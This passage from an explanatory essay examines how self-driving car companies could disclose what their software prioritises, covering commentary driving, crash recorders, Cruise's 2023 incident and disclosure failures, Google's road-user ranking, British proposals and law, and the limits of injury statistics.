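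The decision fields reveal more about an attention architecture than anything on a passenger's screen. But they rank or grade hazards without giving their weights, so two cars could both record the same woman as the main hazard even if only one would slow down for her.

A car that overestimates a risk but gives it too little weight can behave exactly like one that gets both right, so observers can't distinguish the two by watching them. If both cars reported their predictions in the perception fields, a regulator could see which one considered a pedestrian more likely to step out. Staged tests could then narrow down how much weight each car gives that risk.

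Reed and colleagues designed the scheme to protect trade secrets. They draw a "bubble" around the software and let only the standard fields out, so a company would not have to explain how it arrived at the values in those fields. They reason that any self-driving car must already work out this information to drive.

That was a reasonable assumption about software with separate stages, but it is doubtful for an end-to-end model, which may never compute a list of hazards. Its developers would have to train an extra network to fill in the fields, and that network would produce labels alongside the driving software, as in the simpler version of CW-Net. The labels might describe the street accurately without explaining why the car acted as it did. Reed and colleagues recognise that machine learning can make some of the processing inaccessible, but they argue that a system with lives at stake should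 still be transparent.

They expect the record to take up about a megabyte per hour and suggest starting with ten readings a second. That leaves about 28 bytes per reading, barely enough for "pedestrian, 24 metres, 93%". On a street with dozens of objects, the software would need to compress the record heavily or leave most objects out, and the rule for what to leave out would be another hidden set of priorities.

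### Checking the commentary against the street

A regulator reading a car's commentary can't see the road, as an instructor beside a police driver can, and so can't tell whether the car missed a pedestrian or the pavement was empty. Reed and colleagues give the example of a car that narrowly misses a pedestrian it never detected. The commentary would not mention the near miss. Likewise, a car that fails to detect a red light won't report that it drove through one.

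They suggest several ways to get an independent account of the scene. After a serious incident, investigators could compare the commentary with video from the car, roadside cameras or other vehicles. Expert observers could ride along. In a simulator, testers know where every object is and can score the commentary exactly, although a simulated street may be easier to interpret than a real one.

The software could also produce a commentary while a human drives. This would let testers see what the software misses without putting anyone at risk, but the commentary couldn't show how the car would handle situations that its own driving creates.

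None of these checks covers ordinary driving, when no observer is present and nobody has a reason to look at the video. A regulator could compare random samples of commentary with raw footage, but if the software misses one pedestrian in 1,000, a sample containing 1,000 pedestrians has about a 37% chance of including no misses.

Companies might also write the commentary after the drive, from their own stored data, to avoid burdening the car's computers. Reed and colleagues would allow this if the process were open enough to rule out manipulation. They also mention a separate recorder with no access to the driving software, which seems safer when the company has something to lose.

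### From proposal to standard

The proposal is based on a literature review and interviews with six people from organisations such as Nissan, Thatcham Research and the Law Commission. None came from a company running robotaxis. The report's first recommendation was to ask developers whether they could supply the data.

The ITU (2022), the UN's telecommunications agency, described a data protocol for monitoring how well automated vehicles in service understand a situation, judge its risks and respond. BSI's *CAV Standards Roadmap 2022* (2022) listed safety benchmarking and real-time monitoring as subjects for standards. BSI's *Behaviour taxonomy for automated driving system (ADS) applications* (2025) classifies the behaviours of automated vehicles and other road users. Such a shared vocabulary would help companies write comparable commentaries, but it doesn't require them to write any.

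In IMI's *How do we keep AVs safe on the road?*, written after his research in 2022 and 2023, Nick Reed, the proposal's lead author, still described commentary driving as a technique under development with BSI. No rule in Britain, at the UN or in California requires a company to produce such a commentary.

### What a crash recorder keeps

Crash recorders are much better established. An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, when an event such as an airbag deployment or a sudden change of speed triggers it. A second device, the data storage system for automated driving, logs when the software took over, when it asked the driver to take control and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. Its log can show whether the software or the driver was in control, but it may not show why the software drove as it did.

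Reed and colleagues summarise a recommendation from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, whose members have included Ford, General Motors and Volkswagen. It covers data on the state of the vehicle, what the sensors detected, and "saliency", meaning what the software treated as important. Saliency data would give an investigator direct evidence of what the software was prioritising before a crash. BSI's *New standard to promote good data management practices in automated vehicle trials* (2021) announces a standard that also covers data kept for investigating incidents.

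The main limit of a crash recorder is that it stores data only when an event triggers it. Reed and colleagues think a near miss would probably not count as an event under the consortium's definition. If a car passed ten centimetres from the woman at the kerb without braking, the recorder would store nothing, but a commentary would include the distance if the software had detected her.

The *Minimum Dataset Specification* from TRL, a British transport research organisation, separates lagging measures of safety from leading ones. Collisions are lagging measures because they count harm already done. Near misses are leading measures, and there are far more of them to learn from. Most crash recorders are used to study collisions, whereas the case for commentary driving depends largely on learning from near misses.

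### Cruise's records and what regulators heard

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about six metres while she was trapped underneath.

Exponent, an engineering firm working for Cruise's lawyers, found from the car's data that it moved a second time because the software had classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The software therefore tried to move the car out of traffic, when it should have kept it where it was. A camera still had the woman's legs in view, but the software stopped tracking her as a pedestrian. As in Tempe, the software had sensor data about a person but misclassified the event.

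Regulators did not get this account at first. Cruise staff showed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a video at a meeting the next day. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that staff never described the dragging aloud and relied on officials to notice it in the video, which connection problems had probably interrupted.

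Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine for it.

A better recorder would not have prevented Cruise's poor disclosure on 3 October, because the company already had the crucial footage and chose what to say about it. A standard record sent straight to the regulator would have included the car's speed after the impact, and anyone who plotted it would have seen that the car started moving again. Officials would still have needed the time and skill to look. If Cruise had compiled the record itself from stored data, they would also have had to trust the same company to do so honestly.

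Regulators can ask for more than what a company chooses to disclose. Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *AI4People*, recommend that each jurisdiction consider naming an organisation with the right to examine a car's code and data after a fatal crash. They reject complete real-time oversight as impractical. Access after a death is a modest demand, and it would not have covered the Cruise case, because the pedestrian survived.

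### Google's ranking and where it came from

Each record describes a single drive, but people deciding whether they want these cars in their city need to know what the cars prioritize in general. The best-known public statement of those priorities is a sentence from 2015, according to which Google's cars gave highest priority to avoiding vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and then stationary objects.

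The sentence is based on a talk by Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, at the US transport department's Volpe Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Washington Post reported it on 1 December 2015, and the Daily Herald reprinted the report as *Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'*. The wording is the reporter's paraphrase. The Volpe Center's own account of the talk, *Realizing Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016), doesn't mention the ranking. According to Ethics Alarms' *Self-Driving Car Ethics* (2017), a version in Urmson's own words appeared in the Los Angeles Times in March 2016, where he said the cars would "try hardest to avoid hitting unprotected road users".

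The ranking is genuine, but Urmson first gave it aloud, in answer to a question about the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whom to sacrifice when someone must be hit. He was explaining why his team didn't think in those terms. He said the car couldn't judge one person's worth against another's, "convict versus nun", and he instead ranked types of object that the software could recognise.

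Even an accurate summary of the types of risk a system considers does not show how it weighs them against each other. It omits numbers like those in a Google patent reported by the cycling website road.cc, which gave example "risk magnitudes" of 5,000 for being hit by a truck, 20,000 for a head-on crash with a car and 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian. Google used these numbers only to demonstrate the method and did not present them as its real settings.

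Suppose a planner multiplies each magnitude by the chance of the event. One trajectory has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a head-on crash, with a magnitude of 20,000, and scores 20. Another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian, with a magnitude of 100,000, and scores 10. The planner picks the second and shifts the risk to the pedestrian, even though pedestrians rank first. If the magnitude for hitting a pedestrian were 300,000, the second trajectory would score 30 and the planner would pick the first. Urmson's sentence is consistent with both settings, so outsiders can't use it to tell which trajectory a car would take.

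The sentence would also fit a third car that never accepts extra risk to a pedestrian to spare a vehicle, and a fourth that uses the ranking only when a crash is unavoidable. It doesn't mention passengers. The ranking applies only after the software has classified an object, so it would not have protected the woman in Tempe during the seconds when she was classified as a vehicle.

Waymo (2019) told the public that its cars scan for pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles, road workers, animals and obstructions, and use speed, trajectory and road context to predict how they will move. Such a list shows that the developers considered road workers, but not how much room the cars give them.

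### The British proposals of 2022

Another defect of a vague ranking is that no behaviour could prove it false. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on law reform, raised a stricter option in their 2018 consultation on automated vehicles. They asked whether developers should have to publish their ethics policies, including any value they place on human lives.

The UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) sets out a detailed scheme developed by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body. The scheme centres on a "safe and ethical operational concept", a document in which a company would state the constraints on how its car moves, signals and protects itself, and which constraint takes priority when two conflict.

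To take two invented examples, one constraint might be to leave 1.5 metres beside a pedestrian, and another to stay on the car's own side of a solid white line. If a van narrows the street so that the car can't pass while meeting both, the document would have to specify whether the car crosses the line, passes closer to the pedestrian or waits. That is far more informative than a ranking of road users, because a member of the public could compare it with what the car does.

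Under the scheme, the regulator would define reportable incidents in terms of departures from the company's own document. A company that promised to leave 1.5 metres but regularly left one would produce evidence against itself. This is the scheme's best feature, but it also gives companies a reason to promise very little. The proposals try to prevent this by requiring the authorities to review the document before allowing any car to drive itself.

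The Centre was less clear about how much the public would see. It recommended in one place that the whole document be made public after authorisation, and in another that only a summary be published. A summary could easily shrink back to something like Urmson's sentence. The Centre separately recommended an accessible summary of the safety case (the company's evidence-backed argument that the car is acceptably safe) that clearly states what the car can and can't do within its operational design domain.

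Regulators would get more. A company would have to design its car so that someone could explain its key decisions, both in set test scenarios and in the period leading up to a collision, a near miss or another reportable event. The explanation would have to be good enough to identify the cause and fix it. Many of the written reasons that driving models now produce would fail this standard, because changing them does not change how the car drives.

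The UK Government paper expected image recognition to stay partly opaque, but described the parts of the software that set speed and direction as often rules-based and so easier to explain. Since then, Waymo, NVIDIA and others have come to use trained networks for more of those decisions. The requirement would therefore be harder to meet in 2026 than it looked in 2022, but that is not a reason to drop it.

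### What people said they wanted

The same paper reports a survey of 4,860 members of the British public by the research project Driverless Futures?

| Statement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Companies must be able to explain their vehicles' actions | 91% agreed |
| Investigators must get all the data after a collision | 92% agreed |
| It must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself | 86% agreed |
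| Companies should publish full details of how their AI works | 68% preferred this |
| Companies should be able to keep those details private | 12% preferred this |

The last two rows were alternatives, and about 20% chose neither. More people wanted explanations than publication, but those who chose publication outnumbered those who chose privacy by more than five to one.

These answers are strong evidence of a general attitude, but they do little to support any particular rule. It is easy to agree that a company must be able to explain itself, and the questions as reported left out possible drawbacks such as slower development or help for rivals. Taken literally, "full details" would also mean publishing the internal numbers of every network. Those who chose that option presumably wanted to know what the cars do and why, which they could not learn from a file of several billion numbers.

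Labelling is the simplest demand in the survey. The Centre recommended clear external labels on self-driving cars, and a signal showing the current mode on any that a person can also drive. Its main argument was that people have a right to know what kind of driver they are sharing the road with. Today's self-driving cars are often recognisable by their sensors, but the sensors are likely to shrink until nobody can identify the cars by sight.

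There are reasonable arguments against labelling self-driving cars. People who recognise one may behave differently around it, for instance by cutting in because they assume it will brake. Companies may also come to expect others to make allowances for their cars, as drivers do for learners, and so shift some of their responsibility onto pedestrians. The Centre thought this shift would happen anyway and that it was better to manage it openly. It also recommended that companies not require vulnerable road users to carry or wear devices that make them easier to detect.

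A label showing that a car is driving itself is useful to a pedestrian at the kerb, because she then knows that looking for the driver's eyes is pointless. But she learns nothing from it about how the software treats people at kerbs.

### What the law requires

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases authorisation on a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The UK Government's *Automated Vehicles*, a consultation on a draft of that statement, explains that officials will use the principles to decide whether a car may drive itself on public roads. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold or falsify safety information, a gap that Cruise's conduct exposed in California, and creates inspectors to investigate incidents. The government aims to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

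The UK Government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles* reports that respondents to an earlier round of questions wanted the principles to help the public understand the technology. Several also asked that Britain copy the UN's standards for storing and reporting data, so that companies would not have to prepare the same evidence twice.

UN vehicle regulations bind only the countries that apply them, and the United States does not. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a log of who was in control and when. Regulation 160 specifies what an event data recorder must store. UN working parties have drafted a broader regulation on automated driving, which relies on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from cars in service.

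California's vehicle code requires an autonomous car to save its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the manufacturer must keep it for three years. Thirty seconds is several times longer than the entire sequence of events in the Tempe crash. Since July 2026, police in the state have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. NHTSA, the federal regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes.

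These rules mostly concern what a company stores and what it gives to officials. None requires the company to tell the public how its software ranks road users, let alone how much more weight it gives one than another. The British scheme could come closest to doing so, depending on how much of each company's safety case the government decides to publish.

### Secrecy, exploitation and updates

Companies object that disclosure would give away valuable work. Commentary driving partly addresses this objection because it reports results, not methods, and Reed and colleagues would have regulators share only combined, anonymous findings. But a rival with enough of Waymo's commentary might still train a network to imitate Waymo's cars, which is a good reason to keep bulk records with regulators. This risk does not justify keeping the order of priorities secret, since a rival would learn little from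 reading that the car waits for pedestrians before it crosses a white line.

The Centre pointed to a compromise used in aviation. Airbus, Rolls-Royce and other partners share design data through a platform called APROCONE, where each partner controls what the others can see. Crash investigators handling cases from several companies could use a similar platform. The public would still have to trust the people with access, because it would not see the data itself.

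People may also take advantage of what they learn from disclosure. Lütge and colleagues warn that if people know self-driving cars keep their distance, drivers may become more aggressive around them and pedestrians more willing to cross anywhere. Geisslinger and colleagues had the same concern when they gave less weight to people who break traffic rules.

Companies can publish the order of their constraints and give exact thresholds and known weaknesses to the regulator alone. People can already learn most of how the cars behave by watching them on the street. A commuter who cuts in front of a robotaxi twice and sees it brake has learned that it yields, so secrecy mainly protects against people with no experience of the cars. Stating that the car yields to merging traffic is therefore fairly harmless, but publishing the precise gap at which it yields would show drivers how to push in. Publishing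 a list of clothing or patterns that the perception system tends to miss would also invite misuse.

Updates are the hardest problem, because a company may replace its software a month after publishing an honest account of it. The Centre proposed that a company revise its safety case report when it changes the priorities between its rules in a way that could shift risk from one class of road user to another. It would not have to revise the report for minor improvements, such as a smoother path that saves energy.

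Sorting changes by what the engineers meant to alter would probably have missed Waymo's school bus fault, which followed an update to the prediction software. Retraining a network can also change how the system weighs pedestrian safety against delay, even if no one edits a rule.

A change in the car's behaviour would be a better trigger for disclosure. Before each release, the company could run the old and new software through the same few thousand simulated scenes and report those in which the car now gives someone noticeably more or less room. This would catch a shift in priorities whatever its source, as long as the scenes included a situation in which the shift affected the car's behaviour.

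### Are crash statistics enough?

Some people would rely on injury counts instead of disclosure. They argue that if a fleet hurts far fewer people than human drivers do over the same distance, what its software prioritizes is the company's business. Injury statistics do have real strengths. They work equally well for every kind of software, including end-to-end models that nobody can interpret, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation can't improve them. They also measure what most people ultimately care about.

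Researchers have also made such measures more sensitive. Waymo (2024) used data from the German In-Depth Accident Study, which covers thousands of crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users over more than two decades, to estimate how likely a given collision is to injure someone. A hundred minor collisions with a 1% chance of serious injury each then count as one expected serious injury, so a company can estimate the risk without waiting for an injury to occur.

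Rare harms remain hard to measure. Suppose human drivers kill one child pedestrian per 500 million miles (an invented figure). If a fleet drove 200 million miles without killing one, the usual 95% upper limit on its true rate would be three deaths per 200 million miles, or about one per 67 million. The fleet could therefore have a true rate seven times that of human drivers without having killed a child pedestrian. The company would also have since replaced the software that drove many of those miles.

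Total deaths can fall even as the risk to one group rises. If human drivers kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians over some distance, and self-driving cars kill 10 occupants and 45 pedestrians over the same distance, total deaths fall from 100 to 55 but walking becomes more dangerous. Separate figures for each group would show this, and the Centre asked regulators to collect data on who benefits and who is harmed. It noted that since 2000, American roads had on average become safer for drivers and more dangerous for pedestrians.

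Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) rejects "fewer deaths" as a goal. It argues that the phrase makes people accept some killing as unavoidable, when protected cycle lanes and compulsory emergency braking could remove the choice. This is a fair criticism of any standard that only requires cars to be safer than human drivers. It also applies to published rankings, because a car has fewer occasions to rank a cyclist against anything on a street with a protected lane.

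Injury figures are still the best evidence for deciding whether a fleet should be on the road, and a well-written statement of priorities should not outweigh a bad record. The figures are much less useful for finding out what to fix. A crash total doesn't show whether the system failed to detect something or detected it and gave it little weight, and it omits dangerous behaviour that ends without contact. Austin's school district found Waymo's illegal passes on video rather than in collision data.
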